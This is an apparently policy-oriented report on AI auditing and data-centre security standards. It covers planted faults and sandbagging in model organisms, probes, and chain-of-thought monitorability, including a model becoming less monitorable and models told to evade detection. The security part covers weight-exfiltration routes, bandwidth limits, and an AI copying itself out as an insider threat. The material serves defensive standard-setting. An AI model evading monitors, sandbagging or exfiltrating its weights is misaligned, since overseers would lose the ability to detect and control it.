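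Asking a model to explain its decisions can work as well as using interpretability tools. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 small models to follow a hidden rule when making yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car. An AI agent saw ten decisions and had to predict others. When the models explained their rules truthfully, reading the explanations worked at least as well as any interpretability tool. When the explanations were false or missing, tools that use gradients improved accuracy by three to five percentage points. Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit.

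An auditing game with a handful of models can't reliably detect gains of this size. Suppose auditors find 35% of planted faults without a tool and 50% with it. A tester would need about 170 separate models in each group to have an 80% chance of showing that the difference isn't luck. Auditing ten models 17 times each wouldn't be enough, because a tool that works on a model once will tend to work on it again.

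### How realistic the planted faults are

The way researchers plant a fault affects how easy it is to find. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven training methods to give small models harmless quirks, such as mentioning submarines whenever a conversation turned to the military. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, but interpretability tools still usually did far better on some of these models than on others. Which training method made a quirk easiest to find depended on the quirk, the tool and the underlying model. Quirks were generally much harder to find in models that had learned them by imitating another model's answers.

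Planting a fault can also damage the rest of the model. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, tested 80 of the *Pando* models and found that their chat quality had fallen to 85.7% of the original model's. When they retrained these models with a gentler method, the logit lens, a tool that translates a model's intermediate activations into words, improved most on the models whose general abilities recovered most. A damaged model can therefore make a tool look worse than it is. Other planted faults have the opposite effect because they leave obvious traces in the activations.

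Wang and colleagues' checks would make a good reporting format. For each planted fault, the tester reports how often the model shows the fault when it should, and how often it does so when the trigger is absent. The tester then compares the model with the original on general knowledge and chat quality, and reports whether a judge can tell the two models' written reasoning apart. Finally, the tester checks whether the activations reveal the fault even on unrelated text.

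Faults that arise by themselves may be even harder to find. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, looked for odd behaviour in ordinary use and found its causes by experiment. For example, Google's Gemma 3 misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 answers. When the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the error in only one of 30 answers.

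They then tested whether three tools that read activations helped an AI agent predict the effect of such edits. None of the tools helped on either of the two models. Their outputs usually included both the edited feature and the behaviour, but almost never connected them. One tool's output explicitly gave a cause for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. The experiment excluded methods that change activations, such as the swaps used in circuit tracing, so it doesn't show whether those would help.

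### Probes and rare events

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations and estimates whether, for example, the model is deceiving the user. In that case, its developer trains it on activations recorded from examples labelled as deceptive or honest. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes how researchers first used probes to find out what information activations contain, and later adapted them as safety monitors. Probes need little computation because the model has already produced the activations, whereas a text monitor has to run another language model over the output.

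A probe with impressive test scores can still be wrong most of the time it raises an alarm. Suppose it catches 90% of bad cases and raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless ones, and 1 case in 1,000 is bad. In 100,000 cases, it raises 90 correct alarms and 999 false ones, so only about 8% of its alarms are correct. The general formula is

> share of correct alarms = (c × b) / (c × b + f × (1 − b))

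where c is the share of bad cases caught, f is the false-alarm rate and b is the base rate, the share of all cases that are bad. On a test set where half the cases are bad, 99% of the same probe's alarms would be correct. A standard should therefore require developers to calculate this figure for the base rate they expect in use, and to justify that estimate.

Whether 8% is good enough depends on what happens after an alarm. If a person spends five minutes on each one, checking 1,089 alarms takes about 91 hours, while checking all 100,000 cases would take over 8,000. If each alarm automatically closes a customer's account, 999 innocent customers lose their accounts. For half the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.09%. To show a rate that low with 95% confidence, a tester would need about 3,300 harmless cases with no false alarms.

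Developers often report AUROC instead, the probability that a probe scores a random bad case higher than a random harmless one. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) tested a monitor for AI agents that combined activations with the agent's visible behaviour. On one dataset its AUROC was 0.957, where 1 is perfect, but it caught only 64% of bad cases at a 5% false-alarm rate and 74% at 10%. It therefore missed the researchers' preset target of at least 80% at both rates, although adding activations did improve on using visible behaviour alone.

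The harmless test cases should include unusual ones. In the sandbagging game, a probe correctly flagged one of the sandbaggers but also raised false alarms over harmless habits, such as overusing double negatives. The auditors didn't trust it enough to rely on it.

### Scoring written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. Its monitorability is how well a monitor, usually another language model, can detect a particular behaviour from this text. One common score, explained in *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026), multiplies the share of bad cases the monitor catches by the share of harmless cases it clears. A monitor that catches 80% of bad cases and clears 90% of harmless ones scores 0.72. One that flags everything scores 0, and flipping a coin gives 0.25.

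A monitor that catches 90% and clears 80% also scores 0.72, but raises twice as many false alarms, so developers should publish both rates as well as the score. They should also report how well the monitor does without the reasoning. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) measures how much better a monitor does with the reasoning than with the prompt alone. If the monitor is right 75% of the time with the reasoning and 70% with only the prompt, the reasoning has added five percentage points to its accuracy.

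In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) use a language model to score the text of a model's reasoning on whether a person could follow it and whether it contains everything needed to reach the answer. They checked the method on reasoning they had deliberately made worse, then applied it to several leading models, which scored highly. The scores describe ordinary use on difficult benchmark questions, and Emmons and colleagues say developers still need separate tests for models that are trying to avoid detection.

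OpenAI researchers co-wrote a paper that called written reasoning a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor AI agents, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning (*Safety overview*, 2026). The model's system card, the safety report published with it, gives Astra lower monitorability scores "across most output token lengths", as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

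OpenAI's evidence comes largely from tests in which it told the model to avoid detection. It considers Astra better behaved than Sol overall, and in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. But if those flags depend on reading the model's reasoning, a fall in monitorability could also lower the count. For example, if a model misbehaves 100 times and the monitor's catch rate drops from 80% to 40%, the number of flags falls from 80 to 40 even though the model's behaviour hasn't changed. A developer that publishes flag counts for two models should therefore also publish the monitor's catch rate for each.

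The DeepMind and OpenAI results can't be combined into one trend, because they use different measures and models. A standard would need to fix the tasks, the monitor and the length of the reasoning, and require results for both the new model and its predecessor. It also can't rely on reasoning just because a model needs it to solve the task, since *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) reports failures in those cases.

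### Internal analysis before release

Some developers also examine a model's activations before releasing it. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a tool that is now common in these audits. One language model describes an activation in English, and a second rebuilds the activation from that description. The developer trains both to make the rebuilt version as accurate as possible. During the training of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's researchers used such descriptions to find cases where the model appeared to be reasoning about a grader even though neither the prompt nor the model's output mentioned grading.

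A description can be enough to rebuild an activation even if it isn't true, just as a library shelf mark identifies a book without describing its contents. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that the rebuilding task doesn't itself require the text to be readable or related in meaning to the activation. Developers use separate training measures to keep the text in fluent English.

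*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested whether a monitor prefers true descriptions of activations to false ones. In all 320 comparisons, the monitor preferred the true description of an activation to a description of a different activation. When the alternative was a fluent version of the true description containing one to four false claims, it preferred the true one only 56% to 64% of the time. An auditor should therefore treat a description like the one about the grader as a lead and test it with an experiment, such as adding or removing signs of grading in the prompt to see whether the model's behaviour changes.

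In July 2026 Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache, who discussed the work with Anthropic while it was under way, describe its main finding as a set of representations in the model's middle layers whose contents the model can report (*Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, 2026). Gurnee and colleagues found these representations using the Jacobian lens, a version of the logit lens that corrects for changes in how a model represents information from one layer to the next.

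An auditor would benefit from a reliable way to read what a model could report but hasn't written, especially if written reasoning is becoming less informative. *J-Space*, a guide on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, reproduces a small example of the Jacobian lens on an open model, so outside assessors can try the method. But Szablewski and colleagues included the lens in their tests, and its results also depended heavily on how they had planted the quirk.

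### Keeping models easy to inspect

Developers can measure monitorability throughout training and reconsider any change that lowers it. Emmons and colleagues designed their scores for this purpose. Running the tests is a small burden compared with giving up a training method or model design that would have made the product faster or more capable. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* reports that monitorability can improve by itself when models train on tasks with checkable answers, but Astra's decline shows that this improvement isn't guaranteed.

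Another approach is to train a model to predict its own behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues asked models whether an edit to the prompt would change what they had done, then trained them on the answers measured by experiment. The models improved on new cases, including some from a different source, but training them to give open-ended explanations had mixed results. Fully investigating one odd behaviour costs about $1 to $2 with a leading AI model as the investigator, and less than a tenth of that with a cheaper one. The researchers also ran fewer experiments on each behaviour to reduce the cost of producing training data.

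Monitoring after release is a continuing expense. OpenAI now monitors all use of Astra with tools outside the company, at what it calls "significant compute cost". A developer should keep the assessor's test cases out of training, whatever methods it chooses.

### Whether interpretability is ready for standards

Sceptics argue that interpretability is too immature to set pass marks for, and most of the results above support them. A tool that passes on one set of planted faults may fail on another, and Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows which set best resembles the faults of future models. Buyers might also take a certificate to mean that a model has no hidden faults, which no current tool can establish.

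The case for acting now is that a standard can regulate the audit without endorsing any tool. It can require developers to give auditors access to the weights and training data, and auditors to report their methods, false alarms and failed searches in a fixed format. It can also require that auditors be tested with planted faults. Acting now seems the better position, provided nobody treats the planted-fault test as a test of the product. Missing an obvious planted fault is good evidence that an audit is inadequate, but finding one is only weak evidence that the audit would find a subtle natural fault.

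Such a test could have a pass mark. Suppose an outside assessor prepares twelve versions of a model, flips a coin for each to decide whether to plant a fault, and requires auditors to classify at least ten correctly. An auditor who guesses would pass about 2% of the time. Auditors who are right about 80% of models would pass only 56% of the time, so a drafter who considers 80% good enough would need a larger test. The standard should also set separate limits on missed faults and false alarms, because missing two models that commit sabotage is worse than investigating two models unnecessarily.

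The assessor should choose and plant the faults, because the developer could pick ones that its own tools find easily. The assessor should use several training methods and train the models to conceal some of the faults. This takes computing power and auditors' time, and the developer has to keep the deliberately faulty models away from its real work. A test like Treutlein and colleagues', with five models and two hours of an auditor's time, would be a modest addition for a company that already audits every major release.

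## What a data-centre security standard has to require

A data-centre security standard has to make a model's weights hard to steal, because filters, monitors and audits can't constrain a stolen copy. Drafters first have to decide which attackers the standard covers, since that determines how much security it should require. Good passwords and a locked door will stop a casual intruder, but an intelligence service may already have an employee inside the building.

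### Choosing the attacker

The scale from SL1 to SL5 comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the American research organisation RAND (2024). RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights, including cracked passwords, bribed employees and a military takeover. They asked the experts how feasible each attack would be for five classes of attacker, each with all the abilities of the class below. A security measure belongs to the lowest level whose attackers could feasibly carry out the attack it counters. Each level also includes all the requirements of the levels below it.

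| Level | Whom it should stop | Some of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Multifactor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and malicious insiders | Access to weights only through software that makes copying harder |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on output, confidential computing |
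| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone |

Even SL2 rules out some current practices. In a talk published as *Security*, Lisa Thiergart, who leads work on an SL5 standard, says some developers still keep weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops. A standard that covered only the data centre would miss those copies, so the standard has to cover every place where the weights are stored or used.

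RAND's security levels are imprecise. An SL3 system can "likely" stop its attackers and an SL5 system could "plausibly" stop most of its own, but RAND doesn't put a number on either word. Even if a site stops 90% of operations by one class of attacker, there is a 65% chance that at least one of ten independent operations succeeds. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND says its lists of measures are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. The levels are a good way to specify the attacker, but a drafter still has to write the requirements.

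It is better to describe a state attacker by its people, time and access than by the price of an attack. A newly developed way into a web browser might cost $500,000, but a state that already has one can use it again for very little. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes an operation comparable to 1,000 experts working for years, with up to $1 billion and access that a state has built up over decades.

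Algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper to train, are worth stealing as well as weights. In July 2026 RAND extended the scale to cover them in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which lists 44 ways to steal them and defines five further levels, ISL1 to ISL5. According to the report, such improvements halved the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. An insight can leak in a conversation or a few lines of code, so the main defence is compartmentalisation, which means letting few people know the whole insight.

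A developer can protect weights and insights at different levels, such as level 4 for weights and level 2 for insights, an example given by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues. A data-centre standard should specify which assets it covers, because securing the building does little to protect an idea that a researcher describes at a conference.

### Where general security standards fall short

Data centres already follow general security standards, such as ISO/IEC 27001 and NIST's catalogue of controls, SP 800-53. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, compared the most widely used standards with the needs of a data centre that trains advanced models for a single owner. It found that most of their controls still apply, but that the standards rest on assumptions that don't hold there.

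A standard for training clusters should not assume that security equipment can inspect all the traffic. An ordinary company monitors what crosses the boundary of its network and puts firewalls between the parts. In a training cluster, most traffic runs between the accelerators, the specialised chips that do the calculations, and there is far too much of it for the usual equipment to inspect. Many clusters also let one machine read another's memory directly. A requirement to inspect all internal traffic would probably be impossible to meet. The standard can instead require a strict list of the machines that may join the cluster, encryption on the links between them, and inspection where data enters or leaves.

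Another weak point is the baseboard management controller, a small separate computer on each server that lets staff restart and repair it remotely. Guo and Tomlinson (2026) explain in *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a NIST draft, that the controller works independently of the server's operating system, and can install firmware and control how the server starts. Firmware is the built-in software that runs a component, and malicious firmware can survive a full reinstallation of the operating system. An attacker who reaches the management network could therefore take over many servers at once and keep control of them. The Foundation for American Innovation recommends giving this network the highest protection on the site, isolating it and vetting the firmware suppliers. Vetting may be difficult because a handful of companies make the main components and a buyer has little leverage over them.

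General standards also don't cover checkpoints in enough detail. A training run regularly saves the state of the model so that training can resume after a fault, and in a large cluster hardware fails daily, sometimes hourly. Each checkpoint is a portable copy of the model. A run that saved one every hour for 60 days would produce 1,440 copies if nobody deleted any. A standard should require the operator to keep a register of checkpoints, protect every one as strictly as the finished weights, and delete those it no longer needs. Before training resumes from a checkpoint, the operator should also have to check that nobody has altered it.

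The think tank's single-owner case leaves out the added risk of sharing accelerators. Guo and Tomlinson warn that if an operator doesn't clear an accelerator's memory between jobs, the next customer may be able to read the previous customer's data. They also cite research in which attackers flipped bits in a graphics chip's memory and badly damaged a model's accuracy. The simplest requirement is that nobody else's work may run on accelerators that hold protected weights. This costs money whenever those accelerators are idle, so a standard for lower levels might accept verified memory clearing instead.

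Stopping a detected attack can mean halting a training run, and every lost hour is expensive. The standard should require the operator to decide in advance who may order a halt. Otherwise, the decision will fall to people under pressure to continue.

### NIST's four zones and what they leave out

NIST's draft, SP 800-239, divides an AI data centre into four zones. The access zone connects it to the outside world, checks users' identities, and receives requests to the model. The management zone contains the tools that administrators use to configure and monitor everything else. The computing zone has the accelerators, and the data storage zone holds training data, checkpoints and weights. The division is useful to a drafter because each zone needs different rules. For instance, the management zone should never accept input from strangers, which the access zone has to do.

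The draft covers only the computing environment. It leaves the site perimeter, the building, the systems that control power and cooling, the supply chain and the staff to a separate initiative, although its list of threats includes malicious employees and tampered components. Because it uses "AI data center" as shorthand for the computing environment, a contract that required "AI data center security in accordance with SP 800-239" would not cover physical security measures such as door locks.

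The draft also sets no requirements that an operator could pass or fail. Guo and Tomlinson compare AI data centres with scientific supercomputers, for which NIST already has security guidance, and suggest broad measures such as stronger monitoring and human approval for critical actions. Some of the text needs work. For example, it says the average time between a software flaw's disclosure and its first known use by attackers has fallen by "more than 1,000 since 2018", but gives no unit. Someone setting a deadline for installing updates would need that figure.

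NIST took comments from 27 July to 25 September 2026 and intends the analysis to lead to security guidelines. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, a law firm's alert, says the result may become part of federal procurement requirements. Until the guidelines are published, a drafter can use the zones and the list of threats but has to look elsewhere for the controls.

### How to write an overlay

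The Foundation for American Innovation recommends building on SP 800-53 with a control overlay, a set of additions and changes for one kind of system. Many SP 800-53 controls contain blanks. Control SC-29, for example, requires an organisation to use diverse technologies for certain components, but leaves the organisation to name those components. An overlay keeps the text of the control, fills in the blank and adds guidance on applying it.

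Version 0.1 of the SL5 Standard, published in March 2026, is a partial overlay of this kind. For SC-29, it specifies the encryption devices that protect links between sites, and requires at least two devices from different suppliers on each link. PE-3(8) requires an entrance with two interlocking doors at locations the organisation chooses, and the standard sets those locations as every entry to and exit from the protected area.

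An organisation that already follows SP 800-53 can see at once what the overlay adds, but it can fill any blank the overlay leaves open as it likes. Control SC-7(10) requires tests of whether data can be smuggled out, at a frequency the organisation sets. The SL5 draft doesn't specify a frequency, so a site that tested every ten years could claim to comply. A drafter should list every remaining blank and either fill it or explain why the operator is better placed to.

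An overlay can't easily contain requirements that the catalogue has no place for. SP 800-53 has no equivalent to Thiergart and colleagues' building construction rules, so they put them in a separate chapter. Version 0.1 of their overlay covers only what takes years to prepare, and later versions are to build on the US Defense Department's existing requirements for secret data. Meeting every clause of version 0.1 would therefore not be enough to reach SL5.

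### What the SL5 Standard asks for

The standard comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project whose contributors include security staff from AI companies. It describes a network with no connection to the outside world, on which a company develops, trains and uses its most capable models. Smaller isolated networks inside it, called weight enclaves, hold the model weights. Only tested and cryptographically signed code may run in an enclave, and nobody may write and run code there interactively. Researchers, and AI models that carry out experiments, do most of their work in the wider network, where the rules are looser. The accelerators need security features designed into the chips.

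Traffic between sites passes through two encryption devices in series, so that a flaw in one doesn't expose the data. The second device adds little protection if it shares the first one's weaknesses. The draft defines different suppliers as different manufacturers, but two manufacturers may use the same chip or encryption software. A stricter clause would also require the two devices to encrypt with different chips and software.

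The buildings follow the rules for rooms where American officials handle secret intelligence. The walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken enclosure, there are no windows unless safety codes require them, and no wireless devices are allowed. Shielding keeps radio signals in, because a capable attacker can extract information from computers' faint emissions. Under the draft, the racks that hold the most sensitive models need their own shielding of 100 decibels, which cuts a signal's power by a factor of ten billion, though it is still an open question whether they need that much.

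The standard sorts staff into five tiers. Everyone fills in a disclosure form modelled on the one for US government clearances, and the company interviews both the candidates for the top two tiers and their referees. It rescreens people in the lowest tier every 18 months and those in the highest every 13. Two people must approve operations on the weights. Only people in the top tier may enter the protected area unescorted, and at least two authorised people must always be present.

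The escort rule could be among the most expensive in the document. Anywhere people can use the network, including a branch office, has to be inside a protected area, so the rule, read literally, requires every researcher to have either the top clearance, which is meant for custodians of the weights, or a custodian at their side. If one custodian could escort ten researchers, a company with 300 researchers below the top tier would need 30 custodians on each shift. The drafters may not have intended this, and a separate rule for offices without weights would solve the problem.

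RAND's benchmark for SL3 is a useful comparison, because a company could meet most of it without rebuilding its premises.

| | RAND's SL3 benchmark | SL5 Standard v0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Network | May be a secure cloud network | No outside connections |
| Use of the weights | Through restricted software | Signed code in an enclave |
| Data going out | Limit on queries per account | Limit on total bandwidth, enforced by hardware |
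| Building | Guarded or locked, searched for unauthorised devices | Shielded enclosure, at least two people present |
| Staff | Insider-threat programme | The same, with five tiers of vetting and monitoring |

Thiergart and colleagues doubt that a private company can vet people well enough without government help, and they leave open how to screen foreign staff and how much monitoring states such as California and Illinois would allow. They also require operators to hold all outside data in a separate area until it has been screened for content designed to attack AI models, but they admit that no current method is adequate against a sophisticated attacker. This fits the finding above that adaptive attacks got past every prompt-injection detector tested. An assessor can check that the separate area exists but can't yet certify that the screening works.

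The draft treats an AI model that tries to copy itself out of the data centre as a kind of insider, and leaves specific measures against that threat for later versions. It is also written for companies that use their best models internally. A public service has to connect to its customers, and RAND's experts thought that serving them at SL5 would take more research. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes a design for such a service, with separate partitions and devices that let data through in only one direction.

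### Working out the outbound limit

The draft SL5 Standard's last line of defence against theft over a network is a hardware limit on how fast data can leave a weight enclave. An advanced model's weights are far larger than its answers, so a connection slow enough to make theft take too long can still carry the answers. The limit works even if nobody notices the attack. But the draft leaves the right threshold as an open question.

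The time needed to move the weights is

> time in seconds = 8 × size in bytes / rate in bits per second

The table applies this to a model with two terabytes of weights, and to a copy compressed to a quarter of that size.

| Outbound rate | Full weights (2 TB) | Compressed copy (0.5 TB) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Gbit/s | 4.4 hours | 1.1 hours |
| 10 Mbit/s | 18.5 days | 4.6 days |
| 1 Mbit/s | 185 days | 46 days |

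The right column matters more, because a thief may well accept a slightly worse copy. To set a limit, the drafter solves the formula for the transfer rate, using the size of the smallest useful copy and the time for which it must stay secret. If a half-terabyte copy must take at least a year to transfer out, the rate can't exceed about 127 kbit/s.

Rounded down to 120 kbit/s, this rate is enough for five pages of plain text a second, or 432,000 a day, at 3,000 characters a page. That would probably be enough for a research group. A public service sending ten million pages a day would need about 2.8 Mbit/s, and at that rate an attacker could send out the compressed copy in 17 days. The experts RAND consulted disagreed heatedly about such limits. Some considered them an extremely useful tool that needn't hinder legitimate work, and others thought them both ineffective and harmful. Judging by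 these figures, how well a limit works depends largely on what the model is for.

An operator can make a low limit on outbound data more workable by reducing how much data has to leave the enclave. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing the model's written reasoning from its answers, combining results before sending them, and moving systems that need a lot of data into the enclave.

An overlay entry for SC-7(10) with the missing values supplied might read as follows. All the figures are invented.

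> (1) This entry applies to all weight enclaves that hold model M. (2) Nobody shall be able to send a usable copy of M out over a network in less than a year, (3) even if an attacker controls every computer in the enclaves. (4) The measure is the combined outbound rate of all the enclaves. (5) Hardware that no computer in an enclave can reconfigure shall enforce the limit, and the operator shall try to exceed it every three months. (6) The combined rate shall not exceed 120 kbit/s, calculated for a compressed copy of 0.5 terabytes. (7) The operator shall keep the calculation, the hardware settings and daily traffic totals for five years.

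The word "combined" is needed because the draft allows several enclaves at different sites and applies the limit to each one separately. If ten enclaves held the same model and each could send 120 kbit/s, an attacker could take a different tenth of the weights from each and have the compressed copy in 39 days. The operator also has to recalculate when someone finds a better way to compress models.

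The limit fails when the model is small compared with its normal output, as the draft acknowledges. An algorithmic insight that fits on one page would also get through in a fifth of a second. The limit doesn't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a two-terabyte drive, which fits in a pocket, so the rules on devices, searches and two-person approval have to cover that route. An attacker can also train a cheaper imitation on the model's answers without taking the weights.

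The bandwidth limit most affects training across several sites. Companies link data centres because a single site may not get enough power, and the sites have to exchange updates that can be as large as the weights. At 1 Mbit/s, one two-terabyte update would take 185 days. The SL5 draft therefore requires operators to send anything above the limit on encrypted drives. A courier who delivered two terabytes a day would average 185 Mbit/s, but the sites could exchange updates only once a day, compared with 8,640 times if they did so after every training step and each step took ten seconds.

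Nobody knows whether training methods can adapt to that. Thiergart and colleagues mention daily exchanges by courier as a speculative option for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from trial and error. They also ask for evidence on whether two or more encryption devices could make a fast long-distance link safe enough, and say good evidence could change the requirement. If neither option works, a company at SL5 could train a model only as large as a single site could power.

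### Whether SL5 is affordable

A company might reasonably object that these requirements would cost too much and slow its research while competitors carried on as before. The measures that RAND's experts argued about most at SL4 and SL5 were the ones expected to reduce productivity and collaboration. In 2024 RAND thought SL5 was not yet possible and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies. The problem is worse for insights, because protecting what people know restricts their travel, conversations and daily work.

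The SL5 Task Force's main answer is that companies needn't work this way yet. It wants American AI companies to be able to switch to SL5 within three to six months of deciding to, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. Version 0.1 therefore concentrates on buildings, chips and vetting programmes, which a company can't obtain in six months. The task force also points out that the strictest rules apply only in the enclaves, so researchers can still try out new code quickly elsewhere.

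This answers the objection about speed better than the one about cost, because a shielded building costs money whether or not anyone activates SL5. The draft has no cost estimates. The looser regime outside the enclaves also doesn't help much if the escort rule applies everywhere. Before making any of this mandatory, a drafter should ask for the cost of being ready for SL5 and the cost of operating at it.

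The comparison should also include what a company could lose by doing nothing. If a company is a year ahead of its nearest rival and security slows its research by 10%, it loses about five weeks of progress a year, whereas the theft of its weights could wipe out most of the lead at once. On those figures, and leaving aside construction costs, security is worthwhile if it lowers the yearly chance of theft by more than roughly 10 percentage points. The company's own calculation also ignores the harm that a stolen model could do to everyone else, which is a reason to doubt that it will choose enough security by itself. Nevo argues in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that market forces won't solve the problem alone, even though AI companies have strong incentives to protect their property.

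*Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the American think tank IAPS, proposes phasing in a standard, starting with current best practice and working up to protection against states. This seems the most practical course for a general standard, because RAND's experts mostly agreed on the lower levels and companies can meet them with existing products. But a purely step-by-step approach would leave the shielded buildings and the new chips until last, even though they take the longest to prepare. A phased standard should therefore require companies that expect to need SL4 or SL5 to plan for these buildings and chips from the first phase, and to choose sites and sign chip contracts that leave room for them.

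## Judging whether a data centre is secure

An operator can document compliance with every clause of a security standard and still have its model weights stolen. An assessor therefore has to check that the required controls exist, check that they work, and then estimate what an attacker would still need in order to steal the weights.

| Step | What the assessor does | Evidence it leaves | How it can mislead |
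|---|---|---|---|
| Do the controls exist? | Reads documents, inspects equipment, questions staff | Settings, records, interview notes | A control can be switched on and stop nobody |
| Do they work? | Attacks the network, tries to move data out, tries to enter the building | Logs of every attempt, alarm times, amount of data moved | The testers had limited time and skill |
| What would an attacker still need? | Lists the routes to the weights and the obstacles left on each | A written argument with cost estimates | The estimates rest on opinion |

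### Checking that the controls exist

SP 800-53A is NIST's guide to assessing the controls in its SP 800-53 catalogue. Revision 4 defines three methods. Assessors can study documents, equipment or activities (examine), question the people responsible (interview), or operate a control under stated conditions and compare what it does with what it should do (test). Each method can be basic, focused or comprehensive, both in depth and in how much of the site it covers.

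A contract that requires only "an assessment under SP 800-53A" leaves all of this open, so an assessor could hold a few short interviews and stop. It also doesn't specify who does the assessment, because the procedures suit both self-assessments and outside ones, as NIST (2021) noted when it published the draft of revision 5. The final text of that revision, NIST (2022), is the one to cite.

The guide breaks each control into questions. For backups, the assessor asks whether the organisation has set a frequency, whether it makes backups that often, and whether it protects the stored copies. The assessor can examine the backup logs, interview the staff and run the backup process. An organisation can meet such requirements by setting itself an easy target, so the standard should also let the assessor reject targets that are too weak for the threat model.

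A buyer or regulator eventually has to approve or reject a data centre, even though NIST warns that assessments are not about checklists or simple pass/fail results (in its summary of revision 5, reprinted in ComplexDiscovery's *Time to Assess?*). One workable rule is to reject the site if a control fails on any route to the model weights, and to set a deadline for repairing other failures.

Control coverage is the share of required controls that the assessor has found working, with each control counted once for every place it applies. Suppose an operator has to isolate the management controllers on 500 servers and has isolated 490. Coverage is 98%, but an attacker needs only one of the other ten. If the operator's list omits another 50 unprotected servers that arrived last month, true coverage is 89%. Assessors should therefore build their own list of equipment from purchase records and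 network scans.

### Attacking the site with permission

In a penetration test, skilled people try to break into the system. NIST's text for this control, reproduced in Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 CA-8*, says that such a test can show resistance to adversaries "within specified constraints", including time, resources and skills. The test report has to state those constraints, because a buyer learns very little from knowing only that the testers did not get in. A more useful report would say, for example, that four people with experience of attacking similar networks spent six weeks on the test, started with an ordinary employee's account, and never reached the model weights.

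An exfiltration test checks whether an attacker already inside the weight enclave could send the model's weights out. The testers place a dummy file in the enclave, with the same size and format as the real weights but filled with random numbers. They take control of a computer there and try to send the file out, first over ordinary connections, then over the management network or hidden in log files or the model's answers. They record how much of the file gets out, how fast, and when somebody notices. The security staff on duty shouldn't know the date of the test, but a few managers must, so that nobody halts a training run because of a dummy file.

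In a physical entry test, testers might follow an employee through a door or pose as repair engineers, then try to leave with a storage drive. This checks whether someone could carry data out of the building, which limits on network traffic cannot prevent.

NIST cautions that some assessments can take a critical component offline. An operator may therefore prefer to offer an unused section of the cluster for testing. This is reasonable if the assessor confirms that it has the same settings as the section holding the weights.

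### Timing the defenders

Time to detect runs from the attacker's first action until the defenders recognise it. Time to contain runs from detection until the attacker can do no more harm. Time to patch runs from the release of a fix until the operator has installed it on every affected machine, because an attacker can look for any machine that still lacks it.

The amount of data an attacker can take is the outbound rate multiplied by the time to detect and contain the attack. At an outbound limit of 10 Mbit/s and three days to detection, about 324 gigabytes leave, or 16% of a two-terabyte model. That fraction is probably of little use on its own, but data keeps flowing until the defenders contain the attack. If containment takes another two days, the total reaches 540 gigabytes, which is more than a complete copy of the model compressed to half a terabyte. To prevent the loss of a full compressed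 copy, the defenders have 4.6 days for detection and containment together. The operator also has to add up losses across incidents, because an attacker who loses access after taking 16% may come back for the rest by another route.

Average detection times can be misleading. Suppose the defenders detect nine practice attacks in one hour each and the tenth after 30 days. The median is one hour and the mean is about three days, but the tenth attacker had time to send out 3.2 terabytes. If the defenders had missed the tenth attack and the operator had left it out of the calculation, the mean would have fallen to one hour even though the monitoring was worse. A standard should limit the slowest detection time and count missed attacks as failures.

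### Estimating what an attacker would still need

The assessor next assumes that some defences fail, and works out what a thief could do with, for example, a stolen administrator's password and which defences would remain. The assessor writes this up as what NIST calls an assurance case, a body of evidence arranged as an argument that a claim about a system is true. The claim might be that nobody with one administrator's account can get a usable copy out within a year. The evidence would include the exfiltration test and the settings of the bandwidth limiter. The assurance case should also list its gaps, for example that nobody tested whether the second person who must approve access would take a bribe.

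Assessors can compare different routes of attack by estimating what each would cost the attacker. Suppose a network attack costs €6 million and has a 30% chance of success, while bribing staff costs €2 million and has a 25% chance. The expected cost per success is €20 million by network and €8 million by bribery. The site should be rated by the cheapest route, here €8 million, because doubling the cost of the network attack would not deter an attacker who planned to bribe staff.

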